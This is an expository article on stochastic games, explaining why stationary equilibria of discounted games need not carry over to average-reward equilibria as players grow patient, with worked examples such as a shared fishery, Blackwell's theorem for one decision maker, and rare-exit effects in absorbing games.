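# Why equilibria of discounted stochastic games do not carry over to average reward as the discount factor tends to one

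## Discounted and average payoffs in stochastic games

A stochastic game models repeated interaction in which the players' choices affect both their current payoffs and the situation they face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015) describe it in *Stochastic games* as the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists apply it to bargaining, innovation, climate policy and the management of natural resources.

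Payoffs in a stochastic game arrive over an unlimited number of stages, so the theory needs a way to turn a stream of payoffs into one number. Discounting gives later stages less weight. The average reward is the long-run average of the stage payoffs, and it suits players so patient that no single stage matters to them. Discounted games always have an equilibrium in which the players choose actions based only on the current state. Average-reward games are much harder to solve. Solving the discounted game for increasingly patient players and taking the limit gives a solution to the average-reward problem when there is a single decision maker, but this method often fails when there are several players.

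### The model

A finite stochastic game has finitely many players and states and, in each state, finitely many actions for each player. At every stage, the players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and actions determine each player's stage payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Everyone then sees the actions taken, and the next stage begins in the new state.

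Take two boats that share a fishery. The sea is either stocked or empty. While it is stocked, each boat either restrains itself or overfishes, with these payoffs to boats 1 and 2:

| | Boat 2 restrains | Boat 2 overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 restrains | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Boat 1 overfishes | 3, 0 | 1, 1, and the stock collapses with probability 1/2 |

The stock survives one greedy boat but not two for long. After a collapse the sea stays empty and both boats earn 0 forever.

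A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, that may depend on the whole history of states and actions. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, so in the fishery it is specified by one number, the probability of overfishing while the sea is stocked. A profile is a list of strategies, one per player.

When every player uses a stationary strategy, the state follows a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of tomorrow's state depend only on today's state. A recurrent class is a set of states that play never leaves once it enters and keeps revisiting. If both boats always restrain, the stocked sea and the empty sea are each a recurrent class. If both overfish with positive probability, however small, the stock is certain to collapse eventually, so only the empty sea is recurrent.

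The empty sea is also an absorbing state, which play cannot leave whatever the players do. A game with exactly one non-absorbing state is called an absorbing game, and the fishery is the smallest kind. Three quantities describe a stationary profile x in such a game. The absorption probability p(x) is the chance per stage of entering an absorbing state, the non-absorbing payoff r(x) is the expected stage payoff while play continues, and the absorbing payoff r\*(x) is the expected payoff after absorption, given that absorption occurs. If each boat overfishes with probability q, then p = q²/2, r = 2 − q and r\* = 0.

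Irreducible games are the opposite extreme, because play eventually reaches every state from every other under any stationary profile. The fishery would be irreducible if, whatever the two players did, storms could empty the sea and fish could return.

### Discounted payoff and average reward

Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the discount rate. A player's discounted payoff is the expected value of

λ · [r₁ + (1 − λ) r₂ + (1 − λ)² r₃ + …],

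where rₙ is the player's payoff at stage n. The factor λ in front normalises the sum: the weights add up to one, and a constant income of 2 is worth 2 at every λ. Much of the literature works with the discount factor δ = 1 − λ instead, so patient players have δ near 1 and λ near 0.

The average reward is the limit of (r₁ + … + r_T)/T as T grows, but that limit need not exist. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, gives an example with one player, who can choose to earn 1 or 0 at each stage and switches between the two over blocks of factorially growing length. Each block is eventually much longer than all earlier blocks combined, so the running average does not converge. The usual remedy, which Thuijsman also adopts in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, is to use the expected value of the lower limit of the running averages. Under stationary profiles,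 the limit exists.

Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* separates three ways of studying very long games. The first studies discounted or finite-horizon games as they get longer. The second defines a limiting payoff, such as the average reward, directly on the infinite game. The third looks for strategies that do well in all sufficiently long games at once. Trying to carry discounted equilibria over to average reward means trying to get from the first to the second.

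### Equilibrium and the threat of punishment

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In an average-reward ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε in average reward by doing so. The tolerance is needed because, as Thuijsman points out, a two-player game called the Big Match has no exact average-reward equilibrium.

Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium* defines a stronger concept, the uniform ε-equilibrium. This is a single strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium in every discounted game with small enough λ and in every game with a long enough finite horizon, and its payoffs in all these games are close to the same vector. Players who use it need not know exactly how patient they are or when the game will end. It is still unknown whether every finite stochastic game has a uniform ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

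In the fishery, each boat earns 2 per stage when both restrain, but "always restrain" is not an equilibrium for the average reward. A boat that always overfishes against a restrained rival earns 3 per stage. The state stays the same, so a rival with a stationary strategy keeps restraining.

Strategies with memory can repair this. Suppose each boat restrains itself until one has overfished, and from then on overfishes forever. A deviator gains one extra unit at once. After that, it earns 0 per stage if it restrains itself, and repeated overfishing leads to a collapse, so its average reward is 0. These strategies therefore form an average-reward equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). They are also a uniform ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, because no deviation is profitable for small λ, and the best deviation in a game of n stages is to overfish at the last stage, which raises the average by 1/n.

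The most the other players can threaten is to hold a player to the min-max value, the lowest payoff they can impose when that player responds as well as possible. In the fishery, this value is 0 for the average reward. No player will accept less than the min-max value in equilibrium. Threats may be able to enforce any agreed course of play that gives everyone more, provided the others can detect deviations and a deviator cannot secure a good payoff before the punishment takes effect. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, support their equilibria with such threats and note that much of the literature on dynamic games does the same.

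### Why discounted games always have stationary equilibria

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, settled the case of two players with opposed interests, the zero-sum case. Shapley's games stop with positive probability at every stage, which affects expected payoffs in the same way as discounting. In the discounted form that Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, presents, the value v(s) of starting in state s solves

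v(s) = val [ λ r(s, a, b) + (1 − λ) Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ].

Here a and b are the two players' actions, P gives the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. "val" is the value of the one-shot game with the entries in brackets, which is the amount that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can hold player 1 to. If two different guesses for v are put into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most 1 − λ times the largest difference between the guesses. Repeating this step shrinks the difference toward zero, so the equation has exactly one solution. An optimal strategy in each one-shot game depends only on s, so the players have stationary optimal strategies in the whole game.

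When players' interests are not opposed, there is no single value to solve for, so Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, looked for a fixed point among the strategies instead. For each stationary profile x, a player's best discounted payoff against the others' strategies in x solves a one-player version of Shapley's equation and varies continuously with x. Fink maps x to the set of all stationary profiles made up of best replies to it. These sets are convex, and a limit of best replies to converging profiles is a best reply to the limit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore gives a profile that belongs to its own set of best replies, which is a stationary equilibrium. The result holds even if players discount at different rates.

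Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, published a closely related proof in the same journal volume as Fink's. It allows infinite (compact) action sets, uses a minimum stopping probability instead of Fink's discount factor, and relies on Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem.

The existence argument depends on λ being positive. All stages after the Nth together carry weight (1 − λ)ᴺ, which is negligible for large N, so two profiles that induce nearly the same play over the first N stages earn nearly the same payoff. The discounted payoff is therefore continuous in the strategies. For the average reward, any finite block of stages has weight zero. A tiny change in a strategy may have almost no effect on play for a million stages and still determine the whole payoff, so a limit of best replies need not be a best reply.

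### The limit argument

Since Fink's theorem supplies an equilibrium at every positive λ, one can try to reach the average reward from there.

1. For each λ take a stationary equilibrium x_λ of the discounted game.
2. A stationary profile is a finite list of probabilities, and payoffs are bounded. So some sequence of λ's tending to 0 exists along which the profiles converge to a limit profile x₀ and the equilibrium payoffs converge to a vector g.
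3. At each λ in the sequence, no player gains in discounted payoff by switching from x_λ to another stationary strategy.
4. Let λ tend to 0 in these inequalities, and hope that they become the same inequalities for the average reward at x₀.

Step 3 needs to consider only stationary deviations, because a player always has a stationary best reply to opponents' fixed stationary strategies, whether payoffs are discounted or averaged.

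Step 4 would be sound if the profile stood still. For a fixed stationary profile x, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities and r the vector of expected stage payoffs in each state. The average of I, P, P², …, Pᵀ⁻¹ converges to a matrix Q, whose rows give the long-run share of time in each state, and the average reward is Qr. The discounted payoff is λ Σ (1 − λ)ᵗ Pᵗ r, summed from t = 0. Writing Pᵗ as Q + (Pᵗ − Q) turns this into

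discounted payoff = Qr + λ Σ (1 − λ)ᵗ (Pᵗ − Q) r.

Neyman shows that the sum on the right stays bounded as λ tends to 0. Because the sum is multiplied by λ, the correction tends to zero, and the discounted payoff of x tends to its average reward.

How small λ must be depends on x, however. If both boats overfish with probability q, each has the discounted payoff

λ(2 − q) / [λ + (1 − λ)q²/2].

For every fixed q above zero, the discounted payoff tends to 0 as λ tends to 0, which is the average reward after the inevitable collapse. With q = 0.01, the payoff is 1.98 at λ = 0.01, 1.33 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.04 at λ = 0.000001. In step 4, the profile changes as λ shrinks, so the discounted payoff may never approach the average reward.

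The fishery's own equilibria behave this way. Overfishing adds 1 to a boat's stage payoff whatever the rival does, so its discounted gain is λ. If the rival overfishes with probability q and the stocked sea is worth v to the boat, the risk of collapse costs q(1 − λ)v/2. A boat that always restrains earns 2(1 − q) per stage and never causes a collapse. If the boats are indifferent between their two actions, then v = 2(1 − q), and setting gain equal to cost gives

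q(1 − q) = λ/(1 − λ).

For small λ, one solution has q close to λ. At λ = 0.01, each boat overfishes about 1.02 per cent of the time and receives a payoff of 1.98. As λ tends to 0, the profile converges to "always restrain" and the payoffs converge to (2, 2). The game has other stationary equilibria. One of them, "always overfish", is an equilibrium at every λ and gives each boat 2λ/(1 + λ), which tends to 0 as λ does.

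### Four claims that the limit might support

"The equilibrium carries over" can mean any of four things:

- (A) Discounted equilibrium payoffs converge as λ tends to 0.
- (B) Their limit is an average-reward equilibrium payoff.
- (C) The limit profile is an average-reward equilibrium.
- (D) A discounted equilibrium at one small λ is an average-reward ε-equilibrium.

Claim A is the weakest. Convergence along some sequence follows from bounded payoffs. For finite two-player games, *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) shows that one can select an equilibrium payoff for every λ so that the whole selection converges. The proof uses the fact that finitely many polynomial conditions describe the discount rates together with their stationary equilibria and payoffs, which rules out endless oscillation. Claim B concerns only payoffs, so any strategies may support them, including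 strategies with memory and threats. Claims C and D concern the stationary profiles themselves.

For the fishery equilibrium with rare overfishing, A and B hold because the payoffs tend to (2, 2) and restraint backed by threats achieves exactly those payoffs. C fails because the limit profile is unconditional restraint, and a boat can raise its average reward from 2 to 3 by overfishing. D fails by a wider margin. At λ = 0.01, the fishery takes about 19,000 stages on average to collapse, far beyond the hundred or so stages that matter most to the players. But collapse is certain, so the average reward is 0. A boat that switched to permanent restraint would prevent the collapse and average 1.98. All four claims hold for "always overfish", so whether they hold can depend on the family of equilibria as well as on the game.

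Solan (2016), in *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games*, explains why D fails. A discounted payoff is a weighted average of what a player earns in each state, where each state's weight is its share of discounted time. If an equilibrium is frozen while the players become more patient, the weights shift. In the frozen fishery profile, the stocked sea has 99.5 per cent of the weight at λ = 0.01 and none in the limit. Solan shows that this shift can push a player's payoff below the min-max value, and that limit profiles can also leave a player below it, so C fails too. Because some of the claims hold and others fail even in a game as small as the fishery, each claim must be checked separately in every game below.

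## Why the limit works for a single decision maker

A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, and its equilibria are the optimal strategies. The limit argument therefore works if a strategy that is optimal for discount factors close to one also gives the best long-run average reward. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that it does whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

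A worker earns 1 per stage and can move permanently to a better job, earning 0 for one stage and 2 at every stage after that. Staying forever is worth 1 and moving at once is worth 2(1 − λ), so the worker stays if λ is above 1/2 and moves if it is below. The two payoffs are equal only at λ = 1/2, where the discount factor δ = 1 − λ is also 1/2, so moving remains the better choice as δ rises from there towards one. Moving is also better under average reward, which is 2 for moving and 1 for staying.

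### Blackwell's theorem

A policy here means a pure stationary strategy, which picks one definite action in each state. Blackwell's theorem states that some policy is optimal from every starting state for all λ below a positive threshold, and that this policy also maximises the average reward. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. Renault gives a version of the following proof, as do Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*.

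1. With one player, the "val" in Shapley's equation becomes a maximum over actions, and a policy that picks a maximising action in every state earns the value v. With n states and k actions in each, there are only kⁿ policies, and at every λ one of them is optimal.

2. Fix a policy f with transition matrix P_f and reward vector r_f. Its discounted payoffs v_f solve the linear system [I − (1 − λ)P_f] v_f = λ r_f. Cramer's rule expresses each entry of v_f as a ratio of two determinants, and both determinants are polynomials in λ. Each payoff is therefore a rational function of λ.

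3. The difference between two policies' payoffs from a given state is also a rational function. It is either zero for every λ or zero at finitely many points. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, there is a smallest positive λ at which any two distinct payoff functions cross. Call it λ̄, or set λ̄ = 1 if they never cross. Below λ̄ the ranking of policies is fixed, so a policy that is optimal at one such λ is optimal at all of them.

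4. Each fixed policy's discounted payoff tends to its average reward as λ tends to 0. The inequalities between policies therefore pass to the limit, and the policy from step 3 has the highest average reward of all policies.

Strategies with memory cannot earn a higher long-run average reward than the Blackwell-optimal policy. If A_t is the average of the first t rewards, the discounted payoff equals Σ λ² t (1 − λ)ᵗ⁻¹ A_t. The weights on the A_t add up to one and shift to ever later stages as λ tends to zero, so the lower limit of the A_t cannot exceed the lower limit of the discounted payoffs. The same holds in expectation, and when λ is below λ̄, no strategy has a higher expected discounted payoff than the Blackwell-optimal policy.

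*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the result by dividing the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, with one stationary policy optimal throughout each. The last segment extends to 1, so the optimal policy eventually stops changing as the discount factor rises, unlike the equilibrium profile in the fishery.

### The four claims for one player

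Claim A holds because the optimal payoff is a bounded rational function of λ near 0, and such a function has a limit as λ tends to 0. The payoff's distance from that limit shrinks at least in proportion to λ. The value of a two-player game need not be a rational function of λ. Renault gives a zero-sum game with value 1/(1 + √λ), which is still about 1 per cent below its limit at λ = 0.0001.

By step 4, the limit is the highest possible average reward, which is claim B. The limit profile is a Blackwell-optimal policy, which gives claim C. Claim D holds with no error, since a policy that is optimal at a single λ below λ̄ maximises the average reward.

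The argument also holds when policies tie. If two policies have the same payoff at one λ below λ̄, they have the same payoff at every such λ, so the set of optimal actions in each state does not change with λ in this range. Any random choice among those actions is also optimal, and so is any limit of such choices.

The converse of claim D is false. If the worker could also move by a second route, with a reward of −10 instead of 0 during the move, both routes would have average reward 2, but only the first would be optimal for small λ.

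Blackwell's theorem also has no exact counterpart for finite horizons. In another of Renault's examples, the decision maker alternates between rewards of 1 and 0, and at certain moments can leave this cycle to earn three 1s in a row and then 0 for ever. For small λ, it is best never to leave. In a game with a known last stage, it is best to leave three or four stages before the end, so no single strategy is optimal for all long horizons. Never leaving loses only one unit of total reward. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) considers every way of weighting stages in which later stages never count for more than earlier ones. For one decision maker, a stationary strategy is approximately optimal for the very patient weightings, while games generally require strategies that use the history.

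### Irreversible choices

The proof does not restrict how the states connect. The process may have several recurrent classes, and one action may make most of them permanently unreachable, as the worker's move does.

The timing of the irreversible event can also be random. Suppose one boat has the fishery to itself and earns 2 by restraint or 3 by overfishing, which empties the sea with probability 1/2. Permanent restraint is worth 2 and permanent overfishing is worth 6λ/(1 + λ), so restraint is better for every λ below 1/2. If the boat overfishes with probability q in each period, its payoff is λ(2 + q)/[λ + (1 − λ)q/2]. This is a ratio of two linear functions of q, so it is largest at q = 0 or q = 1, and occasional overfishing does not help. The two rival boats in the earlier fishery had an equilibrium with q close to λ, but a lone boat never has a reason to choose such a rate, so irreversibility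 alone does not break the limit.

### How small λ must be

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest δ above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In terms of λ, this is a threshold λ_B below which solving the discounted problem gives an average-optimal policy.

They warn against confusing λ_B with the point from which one particular policy stays optimal. In their example, the decision maker chooses once among three streams of rewards, (1), (0, 6, −8) and (0, 8/3, −16/9), each followed by 0 for ever. The first stream is optimal for every λ up to 1/2, but the third ties with it at λ = 1/4. An algorithm run at exactly λ = 1/4 may return the third stream, which is worse at every smaller λ. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, although the first stream stays optimal from δ = 1/2 onwards. The tie does not matter for the average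 reward, which is 0 for all three streams.

The optimal policy can also alternate many times before it settles. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, for any finite list of discount factors with an even number of entries, there is a process with two policies where the optimal policy switches at exactly those discount factors. Finding the same optimal policy at λ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 therefore does not prove that λ has passed the threshold.

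A guarantee must come from the data of the process. Each crossing point is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, and a positive root of such a polynomial cannot be very close to 0 unless some coefficient is large. Grand-Clément and Petrik used a related fact about the distance between roots to give the first bound that makes no assumption about how the states connect. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve it by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. For n states, integer rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, their bound amounts to

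λ_B ≥ 1/(1 + K), where K = 4W Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)

and C denotes a binomial coefficient.

They also construct a process that comes close to this bound. In the starting state, the decision maker can do nothing and receive 0, or attempt a climb and receive −(2W − 1). The climb has n − 1 steps, each of which succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure leads back to the start. At the top, the decision maker receives 1 in every period forever. Repeated attempts eventually reach the top, so their average reward is 1, but under discounting they are better than doing nothing only if λ is below roughly 1/[(2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹].

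With seven states, M = 10 and W = 1, that threshold is about one in a million. At λ = 0.0001, which is very patient by the standards of most applications, the discounted-optimal policy is to do nothing, which earns an average of 0 instead of 1. The new general bound guarantees that any λ below about 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ is safe for processes of this size. The 2023 formula gives a threshold below 10⁻²⁷⁴.

Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming can still solve the discounted problem in polynomial time despite such tiny thresholds, because the number of digits needed to write down a safe λ grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But methods whose running time is proportional to 1/λ are far too slow.

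The long waits in the hard example come from random transitions. When all transitions are deterministic, a 1996 result cited by Allamigeon and colleagues implies that any λ below 1/(8Wn³) is small enough for a discounted-optimal policy to also maximize the average reward. With seven states and W = 1, that bound is 1/2,744. Full Blackwell optimality can still require a much smaller λ, because it also depends on rewards that don't affect the average.

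### How accurate the discounted answer is

A decision maker who accepts a nearly optimal average can often use a much larger λ. Suppose that the optimal average reward g is the same from every state. The bias h(s) is the extra total reward, relative to g per stage, that the decision maker collects by starting in state s. Let H be the difference between the largest and smallest bias. Then any policy that is optimal at λ has an average reward of at least g − λH.

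Take an average-optimal policy with transition matrix P that satisfies r = g + h − Ph. Its discounted payoff from state s is g plus λ times the difference between h(s) and a weighted average of later biases, so it is at least g − λH. The discounted-optimal policy does at least as well from every state. Its average reward is the long-run average of its own discounted payoffs over the states it visits, because discounting a stream that is already in its long-run distribution does not change its mean. Its average reward is therefore also at least g − λH.

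In the seven-state climb, H is about two million because the decision maker expects to lose payoff on about a million attempts. The bound is therefore too large to be useful at λ = 0.0001. When H is 10, the loss at the same λ is at most 0.001 per stage.

Recent work has studied how many samples this method needs when the decision maker must estimate the transition probabilities from them. Estimating the discounted payoff to within ε takes on the order of nk/(λε²) samples, ignoring logarithms. Setting λ near ε/H makes this nkH/ε³, the rate a 2022 reduction achieved. By 2024 a sharper analysis had lowered the rate to nkH/ε², apart from logarithmic factors in the accuracy. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) removes those factors. It shows that on the order of nkH log(nk/η)/ε² samples are enough for an ε-optimal average reward, where η is the permitted probability of failure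 and H now includes an added 1, and it proves a lower bound that matches this up to a constant.

Their guarantee for solving the estimated average-reward problem directly has the diameter, the longest expected time to travel between two states, in place of H. The diameter is never smaller than the span of the bias and can be much larger, so the discounted route has the better guarantee. The right λ for that route depends on H, but work from 2025 showed that an algorithm can come within logarithmic factors of the same rate without knowing H.

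### What the proof depends on

With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies, and because the environment is fixed, each policy's payoff is a rational function of λ. The argument also assumes that the decision maker cares only about expected payoffs. *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) explains that the proof does not extend directly to decision makers who also dislike risk, because their optimal payoffs need not be rational functions and their optimal strategies need not be stationary.

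*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives an example with an infinite action set. In the paper's version, only nature chooses, and it tries to minimise the payoff. Reversing the signs gives an ordinary problem for one decision maker. The starting state pays 0. At each stage the decision maker picks any number α from 0 to 1 and leaves with probability α. After leaving, the process pays 1 for ever with probability 1 − α and 0 for ever otherwise. A smaller α therefore makes the payoff of 1 more likely after leaving, but a decision maker who picks α = 0 at every stage never leaves and earns nothing.

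If the decision maker leaves with probability α at each stage, the average reward is 1 − α for every positive α and 0 at α = 0. The discounted payoff is highest at α = √λ/(1 + √λ), where it equals (1 − √λ)/(1 + √λ). At λ = 0.0001, the optimal α is 0.0099 and the discounted payoff is 0.98. As λ tends to 0, this payoff tends to 1, but the optimal α tends to 0, so the limit policy stays forever and earns 0.

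Claim C fails completely here. Claims A and D hold, because the policy for a small λ, kept fixed, has average reward 1/(1 + √λ), which is close to the upper bound of 1. Claim B holds only approximately, since no policy attains an average of exactly 1. With finitely many actions, the available combinations of leaving probability and good-exit probability form a polygon, and the optimum settles at a corner. In this example the boundary is curved, and as λ tends to zero the optimum moves along it toward the one point where the leaving probability is zero.

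### When nature picks the transitions

In a robust Markov decision process, the decision maker knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set and prepares for the worst case. The problem becomes a zero-sum game in which nature chooses the transition probabilities, and the worst choice may change with λ. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how nature's choices for different actions are linked.

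Suppose first that nature chooses separately for each state and action (sa-rectangularity). Nature then in effect moves after the decision maker, who gains nothing by randomising and so again has only finitely many policies to consider. Each policy's worst-case discounted payoff converges to its worst-case average reward, so a policy that is not average-optimal has a lower discounted payoff than one that is, once λ is small enough. Because there are finitely many policies, a single threshold works for all of them, and below it every discounted-optimal policy is average-optimal.

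This argument does not use rational functions, and Blackwell optimality can fail. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct two actions whose uncertainty sets have boundaries that cross infinitely often, so the better action keeps changing as λ tends to 0. The gap between the two payoffs also tends to 0, so the switching does not affect the average reward. The switching cannot happen if the uncertainty sets can be described using only polynomials and exponentials, as nearly all sets used in practice can.

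In the second case, s-rectangularity, nature makes one choice in each state before seeing the decision maker's action, and that choice affects several actions together. Randomising may now help, and the best probabilities may depend on λ. This dependence is harmless in one example, where the optimal probability of the first action is 1/2 − λ/(2(1 − λ)), so no policy is optimal at two different small values of λ. Only the first-stage decision matters there, and the limiting probability of 1/2 is average-optimal.

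The problem is worse when the probability governs a permanent exit. Grand-Clément and colleagues recast the Big Match as a robust process in which nature fixes a number p between 0 and 1. At each stage the decision maker either continues, earning p on average, or stops, after which the reward is always 0 with probability p and always 1 with probability 1 − p. For every λ, the best stationary policy guarantees a discounted payoff of 1/2. Yet every stationary policy has a worst-case average reward of 0, so claims C and D both fail. If the policy never stops, nature picks p = 0, and if it stops with any positive probability, nature picks p = 1.

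A policy that keeps track of time can still guarantee an average of 1/2. It stops at the first stage with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues forever, so its average is (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2 for every p. This works only because nature must commit to one p. If nature can react to the history, policies that depend only on the stage and the state guarantee no more than 0.

The discounted method works again under other assumptions about the process. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) assumes sa-rectangularity and a single recurrent class under every policy and every permitted set of transitions. Its reductions to discounted problems then need the fewest possible samples, up to logarithmic factors. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) covers both kinds of uncertainty under conditions that make the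 best worst-case average the same from every starting state. The total discounted rewards from different states then differ by at most twice the span of the robust bias, however small λ is. A stationary policy is also optimal for the average reward under these conditions, even when nature chooses for several actions together.

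## How rare exits make payoffs jump in the limit

In the fishery, the probability that the boats cause a collapse shrinks with λ. Such exits can change the discounted payoff at every positive λ, even though they disappear from the limit profile. For absorbing games, a short formula gives the size of this effect.

### The weight of an exit

Suppose that the players use a stationary profile with absorption probability p, non-absorbing payoff r and absorbing payoff r\*, and let g be one player's discounted payoff. With probability p, play exits and the player receives r\* from then on. Otherwise the player collects r, which has weight λ, and then faces the same situation again, which has weight 1 − λ:

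g = p r\* + (1 − p)(λ r + (1 − λ) g).

Moving the terms in g to the left gives [1 − (1 − p)(1 − λ)] g = p r\* + (1 − p) λ r. The bracket equals p + λ(1 − p), so

g = α r + (1 − α) r\*, where α = λ(1 − p) / (p + λ(1 − p)).

Solan uses this form in *Uniform Equilibrium*. In the fishery, the boats still collect a stage payoff in the period when the stock collapses, so the weight on r is λ/(p + λ(1 − p)). *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States* (Vrieze and Thuijsman, 1989) and *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Sorin and Vigeral, 2018) use this second form. The two weights differ by at most λ, so they have the same limit as λ tends to zero.

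Discounting is equivalent to ending the game with probability λ after each stage, so α is the probability that the game ends before play exits. For small λ, α therefore depends on the ratio of p to λ.

If p is much larger than λ, play almost always exits first, so α tends to 0 and g tends to the limit of r\*. This can happen even when p tends to 0. For example, at λ = 0.0001 and p = √λ = 0.01, play lasts 100 stages on average before the exit, but α is only about 0.01.

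If p is much smaller than λ, the game almost always ends before an exit occurs, so α tends to 1 and g tends to the limit of r.

If p is close to cλ for some positive constant c, either event may happen first, and α tends to 1/(1 + c). Because p tends to 0, play never exits under the limit profile, yet exits have a weight close to c/(1 + c) in the discounted payoff however small λ becomes.

The following table takes c = 1, so that p = λ, and sets r = 0 and r\* = 1.

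| λ and p | Average wait for the exit | α | Discounted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 stages | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| 0.01 | 100 stages | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 stages | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The discounted payoff tends to 1/2, but the limit profile has p = 0 and an average reward of 0. If the players instead keep p fixed at 0.001 as they become more patient, they are certain to exit eventually and the average reward is 1.

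The timing of the exits also follows from a result of Sorin and Vigeral. If t is the share of the total discounted weight that has already passed, the probability that play has not yet exited tends to (1 − t)ᶜ when p is close to cλ. With c = 1, for example, half of all plays have exited by t = 1/2. When p is much larger than λ, nearly all exits happen near t = 0, and when p is much smaller, nearly all happen near t = 1, too late to affect the payoff much.

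### Why the payoff is not jointly continuous

With r = 0 and r\* = 1, the discounted payoff is p/(p + λ(1 − p)). For any fixed positive λ, the payoff is continuous in p. As λ tends to 0, it tends to 1 for any fixed positive p but stays at 0 for p = 0. Along the line p = cλ with c > 0, it tends to c/(1 + c), which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, depending on c. So no value assigned at p = λ = 0 can make the payoff continuous there.

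The slope in p at p = 0 is 1/λ. At λ = 0.001, raising p from 0 to 0.001 moves the payoff halfway from r to r\*. Step 4 of the limit argument fails when rare exits keep a positive weight, because it requires the payoff of x_λ to converge to the payoff of the limit profile.

The absorbing payoff causes a further difficulty because it is undefined at a profile that never exits, and its limit depends on which exits the players use and how often they use each. Solan and Vieille define an exit from such a profile as a minimal group of players who can create a positive chance of leaving by switching together to particular actions. They call the exit joint if the group has at least two members. When both boats in the fishery always restrain themselves, the only exit is joint, so if each boat overfishes with probability close to λ, the collapse probability is only about λ²/2. A player who could leave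 alone and did so with probability λ would make p equal to λ.

### Why a single decision maker avoids this

If r and r\* are fixed, α falls as p rises, so g moves steadily from r towards r\*. A decision maker who prefers r\* wants the largest available p, and one who prefers r wants the smallest. The actions may also differ in their stage payoffs and in what follows an exit. Even then, g is a ratio of two linear functions of the mixing probability, as it was for the lone boat in the fishery, so mixing does not help.

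The exit probability p of a pure action is either 0 or a positive number that does not depend on λ. As λ tends to 0, p/λ therefore either stays at 0 or tends to infinity, which is why the discontinuity does not affect Blackwell's theorem.

A player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions they use, and this indifference comes from the other players' probabilities. For example, consider a firm with two partners, where at each stage partner 1 works or shirks and partner 2 stays or dissolves the firm.

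| | Partner 2 stays | Partner 2 dissolves |
|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 works | 1, 2 | 1, 1 forever |
| Partner 1 shirks | 2, 0 | 0, 1 forever |

Let partner 1 shirk with probability x and partner 2 dissolve with probability q. Dissolving is worth 1 to partner 2 and staying forever is worth 2(1 − x), so partner 2 is indifferent when x = 1/2, whatever λ is. For partner 1, shirking adds 1 to today's payoff if the firm survives, which is worth λ(1 − q). If partner 2 dissolves the firm, having shirked costs partner 1 one unit at every stage from then on, an expected loss of q. Partner 1 is indifferent when q = λ(1 − q), or

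q = λ/(1 + λ).

This is the only stationary equilibrium. If partner 2 never dissolved the firm, partner 1 would always shirk and partner 2 would want to dissolve it. If partner 2 dissolved it for certain, partner 1 would always work and partner 2 would want to stay.

Here p = q and α is exactly 1/2 at every λ. Partner 1 averages 1.5 per stage while the firm exists and 0.5 after it dissolves, so partner 1's discounted payoff is 1, and partner 2's is also 1. In the limit profile, partner 1 shirks half the time and partner 2 never dissolves the firm. Partner 1's average reward is then 1.5, and always shirking would raise it to 2, so claim C fails. If the partners instead keep playing the equilibrium for one fixed small λ, the firm eventually dissolves and partner 1's average reward is 0.5. Always working would guarantee partner 1 an average reward of 1, so claim D also fails.

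The payoffs (1, 1) remain equilibrium payoffs under average reward, so claims A and B hold. In this equilibrium, partner 2 plans to dissolve the firm at every stage. Partner 1 works at the first stage and would shirk at all later ones, so partner 2 gains nothing by waiting.

The same reasoning makes p depend on λ in many other games. A gain of a in the current stage's payoff has weight λ, while an exit changes the payoff at all later stages. If the exit lowers the player's payoff by b per stage, the gain equals the expected loss when the probability of exit is about λa/b. Vrieze and Thuijsman note that in a well-known game of Sorin's, one player also chooses the exit action with probability λ/(1 + λ).

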